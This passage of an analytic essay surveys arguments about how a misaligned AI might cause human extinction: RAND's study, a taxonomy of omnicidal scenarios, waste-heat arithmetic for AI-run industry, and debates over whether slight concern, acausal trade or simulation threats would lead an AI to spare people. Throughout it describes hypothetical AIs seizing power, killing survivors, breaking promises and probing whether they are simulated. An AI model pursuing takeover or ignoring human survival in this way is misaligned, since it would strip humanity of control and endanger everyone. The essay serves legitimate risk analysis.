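- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed, because it would still have to find and kill the survivors.

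He thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. Axios reported in September 2026 that, according to that year's International AI Safety Report, existing systems could not make humanity lose control. Axios also mentioned recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods people already know about. One commenter answered that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of another method. RAND's findings are good evidence about those three methods, but they can't rule out a method nobody has thought of.

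The group's main objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone they conquer. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI could take control in a similar way, and could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction by any means it chose. This is a strong reply to RAND on whether an AI could kill everyone, because people who have already surrendered can't easily hide or isolate themselves. But it also weakens the case that an AI would kill everyone to win, because if killing about one person in 8,000 is enough to make a country surrender, the AI has little need to kill the rest. It would need some other reason to do so later.

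In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out what a complete argument for extinction would have to explain. They call their method failure-mode analysis, using the engineering term loosely. They list the steps from an initial failure to a permanent disaster and the barriers that might stop each one. An argument for extinction must explain why people could not intervene in time and why nobody would then survive or adapt. It also needs evidence for the whole sequence, not just for one step.

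Sienicki and Sienicki express part of this as a conditional probability. If *F* is a dangerous process caused by AI and *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids extinction given *F*, then the probability that *F* happens and ends in extinction is P(*F*) × (1 − *Q*). Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI causes a war that kills billions, and a 95% chance that some people survive such a war and their descendants continue. The chance that such a war happens and leads to extinction is then 20% × 5%, or 1%. RAND's study is mostly about *Q*, while warnings about hostile AI are mostly about P(*F*). Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either number.

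Vermeer's team at RAND thought that an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither hostility nor an intention to harm is necessary. Both could be right about different routes to extinction. RAND considered deliberate attacks, which would cause extinction only if someone or something pursued the last survivors. A process that made the Earth uninhabitable could kill those survivors without anyone targeting them.

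Sienicki and Sienicki also discuss the irreversible collapse of civilization. If a war destroyed the AIs along with most of humanity, the survivors might never rebuild. Bostrom would call this a crunch. It could be an existential catastrophe even though humanity would be neither extinct nor disempowered by AI.

### When people do the killing

AI could also help to kill nearly everyone without taking over. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify such events by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They define "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, which includes events that some people survive but excludes extinction through falling birth rates. They place each case in the first category that fits and illustrate each category with a story.

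| Who intends to kill? | What happens in the story | Does AI take over? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, jobs and political office, and replace farmland with solar panels until people starve | Gradually, and mostly by legal means |
| States | Automated defences answer each border violation with a larger attack, until the war becomes global | No |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a disease, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine | No |
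| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds and then carry it out | No |
| AI | AIs win a world war with human allies, build an economy that needs no people, and then use the survivors as raw material | Yes |

In the story about AI's own intentions, the AIs seize power while they still need people, and a large part of humanity dies in the war that follows. The AIs keep the survivors comfortable as workers until robots can do everything. They then kill the survivors for materials and fuel rather than to stay in power, since the survivors by then pose no threat.

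Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. They give no probabilities, and a coherent story can still be unlikely. Some of the dates already look too early, such as household robots becoming commonplace from 2027. The stories in which people do the killing don't make extinction certain. The war between states kills almost all humans, the company's disease kills most of them, and the terrorists kill "most or all". The company's vaccinated employees might well survive. RAND's question about the last survivors therefore applies to these stories as much as to a hostile superintelligence.

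These cases also affect how to interpret a forecast. Someone who counts wars and terrorist attacks carried out with AI can coherently give extinction a higher probability than takeover, which would make no sense if takeover were the only way for AI to kill everyone. Preventing such deaths also requires different measures, because even a perfectly aligned AI would not prevent them if its developers or users intended to kill.

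## Resource use and waste heat: how most life on Earth could end

An AI that had nothing to fear from people and only wanted more energy and materials could still kill them, along with most other living things, as a side effect of building. A company that drains a marsh similarly kills the frogs in it without meaning them harm. If AI-run industry grew large enough, it could take the land and sunlight that living things depend on and make the climate intolerable for them.

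People who predict this outcome say an AI might burn living matter as fuel, cover or dismantle the land, capture sunlight before it reaches Earth, or overheat the planet with *waste heat*, the heat that all energy use eventually releases. These processes need vastly different amounts of industry, so some could kill most life long before others became possible.

### Soares's argument from indifference

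In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares focuses mainly on the large amount of energy stored in plants and animals, which an AI could burn to think, invent and build a little faster. Speed matters to an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

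Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to living things would harvest them whenever they yielded more energy than the harvest used up. It would do so even though the Sun offers far more energy than Earth's forests, because it could collect sunlight and burn the forests too.

That follows only if a superintelligence is completely indifferent to life on Earth. Even a weak preference for leaving forests alone could outweigh a small gain in energy, so the size of the gain matters.

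### How much fuel living things would provide

Soares recalled that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but said he hadn't redone the calculation for years. A rough check gives a ratio of about two. By a common estimate, living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning plant matter releases about 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon, so burning everything alive would release about 2.2 × 10²² joules. The Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, counting day and night, over a surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, or about 10²² joules a day.

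The whole biosphere therefore contains about as much energy as two days of sunlight. Most living matter is on land, and if all of it were, the living matter on an average square metre of land would contain about as much energy as seven days of sunlight there. Soares's figure is fairly close for land but about five times too high for the whole planet.

This fuel would matter less to an AI the more energy it already had. The biosphere contains as much energy as people now use in about 34 years, which could be a useful supply for an AI that had just taken over the world's power stations. An AI that collected the Sun's entire output would receive the same amount in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Burning the forests could therefore be worthwhile for an AI only early in its expansion, and even then it would have to cut, dry and transport them. Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, called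 the gain from harvesting the biosphere a rounding error compared with the gain from industrializing as fast as possible.

### Taking the land and the light

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects experts' predictions about superintelligence. In one, an AI covers the Earth's surface with data centres and the power plants to run them. Plants and animals would then die from loss of habitat, whatever happened to the climate. Cities would be destroyed too, and according to one work the paper quotes, they are full of useful building materials.

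In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could also take the Earth apart, turn its matter into probes and send them to other stars. Pulling the whole Earth apart against its own gravity would take at least 2 × 10³² joules, about as much energy as the Sun gives out in a week. An AI that could do this would have been able to kill everything on the surface by other means long before.

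Life on Earth might lose its sunlight before it runs out of land. A *Dyson sphere* is a swarm of solar collectors built around a star to capture most of its output. Soares writes that if an AI built one around the Sun, the biosphere would freeze. The book's supplement adds that the collectors' infrared radiation could cook the Earth instead. Both could be right, depending on where the collectors send their waste heat. If they aimed it away from the Earth, the planet would freeze. If they orbited closer to the Sun than we do and radiated evenly in all directions, about as much power would reach the Earth as before, but as infrared. Clouds and ice reflect far less infrared than sunlight, so the Earth could absorb about 40% more energy than it does today. Much of that would warm the upper air rather than the ground, which makes the surface temperature hard to predict. In either case, plants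 can't live on infrared, so almost everything that depends on them would starve.

The AI could leave a gap in its collectors for the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The supplement notes that this would take some effort, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth and the gap would tend to drift out of line with it.

Christiano thought climate damage from rapid industrialization was much more important than the Dyson sphere, and easier to believe. Simple arithmetic supports him, since the world's energy use could overheat the Earth after only about ten doublings. It would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's output, which is about 20 trillion times present use.

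### From energy use to temperature

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. A car's motion warms its brakes, its tyres and the air, and a computer chip turns electricity into heat almost at once. The physicist Tom Murphy explains on his blog Do the Math that the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, mostly as infrared. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the amount a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

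Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, express this balance as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*F* + *Q* = *τσT*⁴

*F* is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, 238 watts per square metre. *Q* is the heat that industry adds to each square metre, *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero), and *σ* is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The factor *τ* allows for the greenhouse effect, which keeps some of the surface's radiation from escaping. The average surface temperature is now about 288 K, or 15 °C. Comparing the equation with and without the added heat eliminates *τ* and gives:

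*T* = 288 × (1 + *Q*/238)^¼

People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or 0.04 watts for every square metre of the planet. The greenhouse gases they have added to the air have a warming effect of about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Waste heat therefore hardly affects the global climate today. But if energy use were 500 times higher, waste heat (*Q*) would be 20 watts per square metre, and the formula would give a temperature of about 294 K, 6 °C warmer than now.

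A second effect makes large amounts of heat more dangerous than the formula implies. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat and causes more water to evaporate. Beyond a certain point the planet can no longer radiate away as much energy as it receives, and it goes on warming until the oceans have evaporated. Climate scientists call this a *runaway greenhouse*. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, report that it begins when sunlight increases by between 10% and more than 21%, depending on the climate model. If waste heat has the same effect as extra sunlight, as they assume, an added 24 to 50 watts per square metre would start a runaway greenhouse, which would require roughly a thousand times today's energy use.

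| Added heat (watts per square metre) | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings from today | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 9 | 6 °C of warming, possibly enough for a worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 24 to 50 | 600 to 1,250 | 9 to 10 | A runaway greenhouse begins, according to climate models |
| 42 | 1,050 | 10 | 12 °C of warming, with large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
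| 170 | 4,300 | 12 | Average surface temperature of 57 °C; the planet could lose much of its water |
| 430 | 10,700 | 13 to 14 | Average surface temperature of 100 °C |

A given amount of heat would probably cause more warming than the table shows. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with a detailed climate simulation of Western Europe and the continental United States, where industry adds more heat than average. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The gap is likely to widen as the planet gets hotter, because the formula leaves out changes in the greenhouse effect. Adding 24 watts per square metre would warm the planet by only 7 °C according to the formula, but is enough to start a runaway greenhouse effect in some climate models.

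Solar power would heat the Earth less than nuclear or fossil power, because the sunlight reaches the Earth anyway. It would still add some heat, since dark panels absorb light that the Earth would otherwise reflect. By Balbi and Lingam's reasoning, perfectly black panels would add about 30% as much heat as a nuclear or fossil supply of the same size. Running everything on the sunlight that reaches the Earth would therefore postpone the outcomes in the first three rows of the table by less than two doublings of energy use. It could never cause the outcomes in the last two rows, because black panels over the whole planet would add only about 100 watts per square metre. Panels would have to cover between a quarter and a half of the Earth's surface to start a runaway greenhouse. The area needed is probably larger, because clouds do most of the reflecting and would still be above the panels.

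### How fast AI-run industry could grow

World energy use grew by 2.07% a year between 1965 and 2020, according to Abbot and Malani, doubling about every 34 years. At that rate, waste heat would be enough to cause a runaway greenhouse effect in a little over 300 years. Murphy calculates that at a similar rate, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. His university, UC San Diego, explains that he means to show that such growth can't continue indefinitely, not to make a prediction.

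AI could make growth much faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He uses US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaces human workers with robots and computer chips that the economy can also manufacture, and calculates the fastest rate at which the economy could copy itself. He finds that output would double about once a year. The result changes little if the robots and chips cost ten times as much as he assumes, and the doubling time is still well under two years when construction delays are included.

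Today's economy grows more slowly because extra factories would have no one to work in them. People consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Robot workers would remove the labour shortage, so the economy could put most of its output into building more factories and robots.

The first doublings would take longer, because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. If total energy use followed the same path and then doubled every year, waste heat would reach the runaway level about 13 or 14 years after AI became able to do all human work. Binder expects slower growth if the economy gives up fossil fuels, with output doubling closer to every two years than every year. Waste heat would then take 20 years or more to reach the runaway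 level.

People would have little warning in the early years. After six doublings, waste heat would have roughly the same warming effect as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. Three doublings later, it would be enough to warm the planet by 6 °C. At Binder's full rate of growth, those three doublings would take three years.

People could therefore live for years under AI rule before the heat killed them. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher David Dalrymple, who expects humanity to lose control irrecoverably within one to five years but puts extinction 10 to 20 years away. He was writing about AI risk in general, but the heat calculation here suggests a similar delay.

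Binder assumes that nobody invents anything new, so a superintelligence might expand industry much faster. If industry doubled every month, the added heat would reach the runaway level within nine or ten months, but that rate is a guess about machines that don't exist. Duckweed, a floating plant that runs on sunlight, offers some precedent because it can double in two or three days. However, it takes its nutrients ready-made from the water and doesn't have to mine ore or smelt metal.

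Better efficiency would delay overheating only briefly. If the AI learned to make everything with a tenth of the energy, output could double just over three more times before it produced the same heat, which would take a little more than three years if industry doubles annually. Abbot and Malani are more optimistic about an economy run by people. Efficiency has improved by about 1.2% a year, so if the population stayed constant, income per person could grow at that rate without using more energy. But gains of that size can't offset output that doubles every year.

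### Boiling the oceans

In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might boil away the oceans by using them to cool its computers.

The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, at an average temperature of about 4 °C. Heating a kilogram to 100 °C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it to steam takes another 2.3 million. Boiling away all the oceans would therefore take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. At the world's present rate of energy use, supplying that much would take nearly six million years, even if none of the heat escaped. All the sunlight the Earth absorbs would supply it in about a thousand years.

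Most animals and plants would die long before the oceans boiled. Warming the top hundred metres of the oceans by 12 °C takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ joules, one two-thousandth of the energy needed to boil them. The land would warm faster, because only a thin layer of ground takes up heat. If industry doubled every year and all its heat stayed on Earth, it would release enough to warm the upper ocean by 12 °C in about 11 years and enough to boil the oceans in about 22.

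An AI could use the oceans to cool its machines, but this would only delay overheating. Water vapour carries heat away from a machine, but the heat stays in the atmosphere until the planet radiates it into space. The AI could remove this heat by ejecting the steam into space, but that would take more than 20 times as much energy as boiling the water. The oceans might still be useful to an AI that wanted to do an enormous amount of computing in a short time, since they can absorb a great deal of heat before the machines have to stop.

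### Whether growth would continue on Earth

Waste heat could destroy most life only if industry on the Earth's surface doubled in size about ten times. One objection is that industry would run out of some resource first. Binder finds that minerals are unlikely to be the limit. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow growth. Oil would run short, but coal and gas would last much longer, and burning them would damage the climate through greenhouse gases well before waste heat did. RAND's researchers considered the deliberate release of greenhouse gases, but here the gases would be a by-product.

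An AI that wanted to go further would need a huge source of energy besides the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nuclear fusion is the usual suggestion. Seawater contains enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen, to release several thousand times the energy needed to boil the oceans. The AI would have to develop practical fusion power, build fission plants on an enormous scale, or bring extra sunlight from space.

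A hotter planet would also make computers harder and more expensive to cool, because a computer can lose heat only to something cooler than itself. Even a completely selfish AI would therefore have a reason to limit its industry on Earth, but the limit might come too late for living things. Many chips work at 80 °C or more, a temperature that would quickly kill a person. According to a review on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story in which an AI's fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for humans but not for factories. Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots* quotes Yudkowsky as saying on the *Hard Fork* podcast that "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

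Only three to four doublings of waste heat separate the first limit, 12 °C of warming, from the second, an average surface temperature of 100 °C. An AI trying to limit the resources it spent on cooling might stop well before the first limit or not until after the second, and physics doesn't determine which.

The AI could shade the Earth to offset the heat from its industry. If it blocked all sunlight, industry could release 238 watts per square metre, about 6,000 times present energy use, without warming the planet. That would delay overheating by only two or three doublings of energy use, and plants would die without light.

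The most serious objection is that the AI would move its industry into space. Balbi and Lingam list this as one of three possible futures for a species whose energy use keeps growing, along with extinction and an end to growth. Abbot and Malani say that the waste heat limit would no longer matter to a civilization that had spread beyond Earth, and that moving only power plants or industry might be enough. The energy needed isn't prohibitive. Lifting a billion tonnes of equipment out of Earth's gravity would take at least as much energy as the world now uses in about five weeks, though real rockets would need many times more.

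Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that the AI will start out on Earth, and that leaving Earth's resources unused would slow it down. This is a good reason to think an AI wouldn't wait until it reached space before expanding. It is a weaker reason to think an AI wouldn't build on Earth for several doublings and then move most of its industry into space before the ninth or tenth. Moving would delay that AI only if the later doublings were faster on Earth than in space. They might well be, since Earth has air, water, ores and existing factories in one place. Whether an AI with slight concern for humans would spare them depends a great deal on how much it would lose from such a delay.

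Industry in space could also eventually threaten life, because the collectors around the Sun would intercept the light that Earth receives. But that danger would come more than 30 doublings later, when the AI would have far more resources to prevent it.

### Who would stop the growth, and why they might not

After a takeover, people could not stop the expansion, so only the AI could decide to stop it. A single AI in full control could do so, but several AIs might find it harder. Greenblatt argues in his Redwood Research notes that even if most AIs did not want to expand quickly, those that did would go ahead unless the others reached an agreement with them or fought them. Binder similarly argues that if one country bans the robots, another will use them and become far richer, so someone will always be tempted to allow them. He also discusses why competition makes it hard to stick to slow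 growth in an interview with Forethought, a research group.

Binder's argument doesn't depend on misaligned AI. An economy owned by people could also overheat the planet, because the machines would produce the same heat whoever owned them. Human owners might act too late, as they have with greenhouse gases, but they would need somewhere to live, so they would have an overwhelming reason to stop before the planet became uninhabitable. An AI that didn't value living things would not have that reason.

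Christiano thinks an AI is less likely to kill people out of complete indifference than through war between AIs, killing by weak AIs during a takeover, or wanting something specific that conflicts with human survival. An AI of the last kind might want to turn the Earth itself into a giant data centre, or be too impatient to accept any delay in expanding into space. The damage would look much the same as if the AI had been indifferent, but the AI would have a positive reason to use up the Earth, which might outweigh a mild preference for preserving life.

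### Animals, plants and people

Heat and darkness would affect almost every species. Plants hold about four fifths of the carbon in living things, so their death alone would meet the definition of biosphere destruction. Animals would lose their food even where they could survive the temperature. Balbi and Lingam cite simulations by Strona and Bradshaw in which rapid warming of about 6 °C is enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide, because the loss of some species leads to the loss of others that depend on them. Studies that look only at heat stress put the danger at 10 to 12 °C of warming. At least two of the great extinctions in the fossil record involved temperature changes of about 10 °C.

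Microbes would last longest, because some live deep underground and a few can grow at temperatures above 100 °C. They might survive long after the last animal had died, although a full runaway greenhouse would probably kill most of them too. An AI that destroyed every forest and reef would still have ended most life on Earth, even if bacteria survived underground.

The AI could still shelter some people, so humans could avoid extinction even if most other life died out. Sheltering whole ecosystems would be much harder, because the AI would have to preserve millions of species and the relationships between them.

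People could survive the early stages without the AI's help. At 12 °C of warming, large parts of the Earth would be too hot for humans, but the polar regions might not be. People could also build refuges and cool them for as long as they had power. But these refuges would last only if the growth stopped, and after two or three more doublings even the poles would be too hot. If the expansion continued that far on Earth, no humans would survive unless the AI kept some of them alive.

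## Whether slight concern for humans would be enough to spare them

To keep people alive, an AI would have to expand more slowly or build elsewhere. Christiano, Shulman and Greenblatt think this sacrifice would be so small that an AI with almost no interest in people might still make it. *Slight concern* means an AI's willingness to use a tiny share of its resources, perhaps a billionth or a trillionth, to keep humans alive. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a misaligned AI would have even this much concern, or that people would recognise what it led to as survival. Their argument doesn't depend on the sacrifice being large.

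In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano called this the crux of the issue. If sparing humans would take so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more to an AI than anything it could gain from our matter and energy.

### What sparing people would cost

In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that keeping human bodies alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Christiano also guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He adds that anyone who shares MIRI's picture of how AI will develop should expect a delay of only hours or days.

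The delay matters because the universe is expanding, and every year some galaxies pass permanently out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a civilization could still reach about 20 billion galaxies containing at least 10²¹ stars, though slow probes would reach far fewer. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, estimates the yearly loss at about one part in five billion.

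An AI that delayed for a month would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could reach. Greenblatt's own figure, well under a billionth, leaves plenty of room for error, since the AI would have to wait five years to lose a billionth.

The same loss looks much larger in absolute terms. One part in 60 billion of 10²¹ stars is about 17 billion stars, or two for every person alive. An AI that reserved a billionth of its resources for people could cover this loss 60 times over. But an AI that put a fixed value on each human life would wait a month only if it valued a person more than what it could make from two stars. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. This AI would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, far more than it could gain from the Solar System. But at Ord's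 rate of loss, it would wait only about 20 minutes to save them.

An AI that gave people the entire Sun forever would lose 17 billion times less than it would by waiting a month, because the Sun is only one star among 10²¹. Leaving them only the sunlight that reaches Earth would take even less, about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Almost all of the loss from sparing people comes at the beginning, while the AI's industry is still on Earth and in their way.

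Greenblatt ranks three ways of keeping people alive by price. The last column converts his estimates into time at Ord's rate.

| What the AI preserves | Likely cost, as a share of all reachable resources | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's environment, with people living in it | Under a billionth | Up to five years |
| Human bodies, perhaps in shelters on a ruined Earth | Well under a billionth | Under a month |
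| Uploads only | About a trillionth, possibly less | Under two days |

An AI with slight concern for humans might choose whichever option used the fewest resources, such as uploading everyone and letting the biosphere die. Many people might refuse this outcome if they had the choice, even though it counts as survival.

Greenblatt and Christiano assume that AI-run industry would grow very fast. If it doubled only about once a year, as Binder calculates, moving it off the Earth in time to preserve the environment might take years rather than weeks. AI would lose more by waiting that long, but a ten-year delay would still forfeit only two billionths of the resources it could eventually obtain.

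### Why a low price is not a motive

Yudkowsky's best-known reply is the MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He was answering people who want to build AI as fast as possible and say that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky compares the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth $170 billion. Arnault could spare $77 without noticing, but he won't send it to you just because he can spare it. Even if he gave $77 to one randomly chosen cause after another, he would run out of money before reaching three billion causes, and he could spend it on far more things than that.

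Trade wouldn't solve the problem either. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and another needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they swap, the first needs only 25 hours and the second 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that an AI would gain more by leaving people their sunlight and buying what they made with it than by taking the sunlight.

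Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare humans just because sparing them would take few resources. He says his essay refutes only the inference that it would, and that an AI which cared about humanity could easily keep it alive. All human bodies together use a small fraction of the energy in the sunlight that falls on the Earth, so a caring AI wouldn't need a large Solar System to keep humanity alive.

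Christiano agrees that an AI would need a motive, but he thinks a weak one is quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, avoid killing strangers they barely care about, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Arnault may not pay for a given cause, but humanity spends more than $77 on almost anything that anybody values.

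A single AI might not have such varied interests, since humanity's odd priorities come from billions of people, each with some money to spend. Christiano suspects that most minds, including artificial ones, have messy preferences rather than one simple goal. If so, an AI would have many chances to end up with some interest in the civilization that built it.

### Concern left over from training

Training might leave an AI with some real concern for people even if it failed to make the AI safe. Developers train AI systems to imitate human writing, much of which expresses concern for others, and reward them for treating users well. In an exchange with Soares, Christiano pointed out that humans evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone designing them to be. He estimated that people collectively devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures get what they want. Humans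 are only one example, but there is no other highly intelligent species to learn from, and he thinks it odd to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind.

Soares thinks making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. He means concern that would last after the AI had become far more capable and reconsidered its goals. He bases this on two older ideas. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make an AI kind. The *fragility of value* is the claim that a goal which captures most of what people care about, but omits something important, could still lead to a future they would find worthless.

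The commenter who proposed the points system objects that if developers could instil genuine concern for people, their methods would probably also be good enough to prevent a takeover. He gives only about a 1% chance that training would leave a takeover-minded AI with the right kind of concern. But preventing a takeover takes far more concern than sparing people afterwards. An AI that gave people a billionth of the weight in its decisions would still have strong reason to seize power, because it could use nearly everything it gained for something else.

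A stronger objection is that the AI might care about the wrong thing. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an optimised replica instead of keeping existing people. He compares it to humans who want to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might alter the ecosystem so much that little of the original remained.

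Christiano replied that when ordinary kind people find that the creatures they want to help hate the proposed help, they usually try something else. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human welfare to notice that people don't want it to kill them. Soares answered that people's wishes are inconsistent. People might agree to every step in a long series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. An AI might also grant people's wishes before they were wise enough to choose well, as if it let teenagers commit permanently to whatever philosophy they held at the time.

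After the exchange, Soares said he now gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI with arbitrary goals would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. This narrows the disagreement about what the AI would do, but leaves a dispute about whether warping people counts as killing them. By Greenblatt's definition, it does if the AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent.

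### Selling people to aliens

An AI with no concern for humans might still keep them if it expected someone else to compensate it, such as the alien buyers Greenblatt suggests. Even if most aliens weren't interested, a few could provide enough compensation with a small part of what they owned, because keeping humans would take so few resources. Shulman adds that an AI might keep people for their scientific value, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them.

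Soares finds such sales to aliens plausible, but he objects to treating them as an answer to the question of why an AI would kill us. People who ask that question usually imagine the AI leaving them alone, not aliens buying them for a zoo.

The commenter on Greenblatt's notes thinks the aliens would also need an unusual kind of generosity. They would have to regret the loss of humanity in particular, so much that creating a trillion happy beings elsewhere wouldn't make up for it. He estimates a combined 5 to 10% chance that the AI spares people for present or future dealings with aliens. Nobody knows whether suitable aliens exist, so this figure is little more than a guess. The prospect of a sale to aliens also gives the AI more reason to store scans than to protect bodies, since scans take fewer resources to keep and are easier to transport.

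### Acausal trade

An AI might also spare humans as part of a trade with an agent it will never meet. Such *acausal trade* is cooperation between agents who can't communicate or affect each other but can predict each other's behavior.

In the simplest case, two identical robots in separate rooms must each choose whether to help the other at a small loss to itself. They can't exchange messages, but they run the same program on the same information, so they will make the same choice. A robot that understands this can infer that if it helps, the other will almost certainly help too. Neither robot causes the other's choice, but both do better than if they had both refused.

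Agents don't have to be identical to cooperate without contact. Suppose Alice and Bob live in universes that never interact, and each understands the other's reasoning very well. Alice wants more gardens to exist, in any universe, and Bob likewise wants more statues. Alice can adopt the rule that she will build a statue if she predicts that Bob would build a garden for someone with her rule. If Bob reasons the same way, Alice gets a garden in Bob's universe and Bob gets a statue in hers.

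The proposed trade between humans and a misaligned AI depends on other worlds in which events went differently. Writers on the subject often use the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. In some branches, humans align superintelligence and gain control of their part of the universe, while in others an AI takes over. The humans who succeed could devote a little of their universe to what such an AI wants (in the standard example, paperclips) if they predict that the AI would spare the humans in its own branch.

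The size of the payment depends on how many branches humans win. Let *p* be the share of branches in which they succeed, *c* the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing people, and *x* the share that successful humans pay. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips across all branches comes out ahead if:

*p* × *x* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose humans succeed in 10% of branches, and sparing people delays an AI by a month, which loses it one part in 60 billion of its resources. The successful humans would have to give up about one part in seven billion of what they own in exchange. If they succeeded in only one branch in a billion, they would have to give up nearly 2%. Christiano thinks people would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive, so the first deal looks acceptable.

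A looser version, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, requires less exact prediction. An agent in a vast universe treats its choice as evidence of what similar reasoners elsewhere will choose. It might therefore do a little to promote other agents' values, expecting many others to do the same. Christiano thinks this alone could lead an AI to care very slightly about anything that matters a great deal to evolved civilizations. Soares says the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

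Soares's more general objection is that AIs which reason this way cooperate because it gets them more of what they want, not out of friendliness. The people who build a misaligned AI have nothing to trade, because they release it without being able to tell whether it would keep a bargain. Once it has taken over, it already has whatever they could have withheld. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, that a promise made in advance wouldn't help, since nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it. They add that it would gain nothing by giving people a large part of the universe. These arguments are convincing about large concessions from an AI to its makers, but they don't settle whether more successful humans, in another branch, could trade for a tiny one.

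### The simulation argument

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turned this idea into a concrete plan. He traces earlier versions back to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The plan is for people in a future where alignment succeeded, and it works as follows:

1. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build very capable AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
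2. When an AI takes over in a simulation, they watch what it does.
3. If it binds itself to leave people alive and free on Earth for at least a billion years, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. It has to bind itself before it becomes capable enough to work out whether it is in a simulation.
4. If it harms people or tries to test its surroundings first, it gets at most a computer to run on.

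An AI that has just taken over the real world must then decide whether to spare people without knowing that its world is real. Sparing them means giving up one planet if the world is real and gaining ten if it is one of these simulations. An AI that simply wants as many planets as possible therefore does better on average by sparing people if the chance of being in a simulation is above one in eleven. After committing to spare people, the AI could still take the rest of the universe.

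The figure of ten planets is based on the AI losing only the Earth, but it would lose far more by delaying for a month. Matolcsi acknowledges this and replies that the simulators could raise their offer. He also considers the possibility that expanding aliens might claim territory during the delay. If the nearest were 100 million light-years away, he calculates, the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million of its potential territory by waiting a year, and so just under a billionth by waiting a month. The loss could be about three times as large, because shrinking the radius of a sphere by 1% reduces its volume by about 3%. A civilization willing to devote a ten-millionth of its resources to the plan could make up for either loss.

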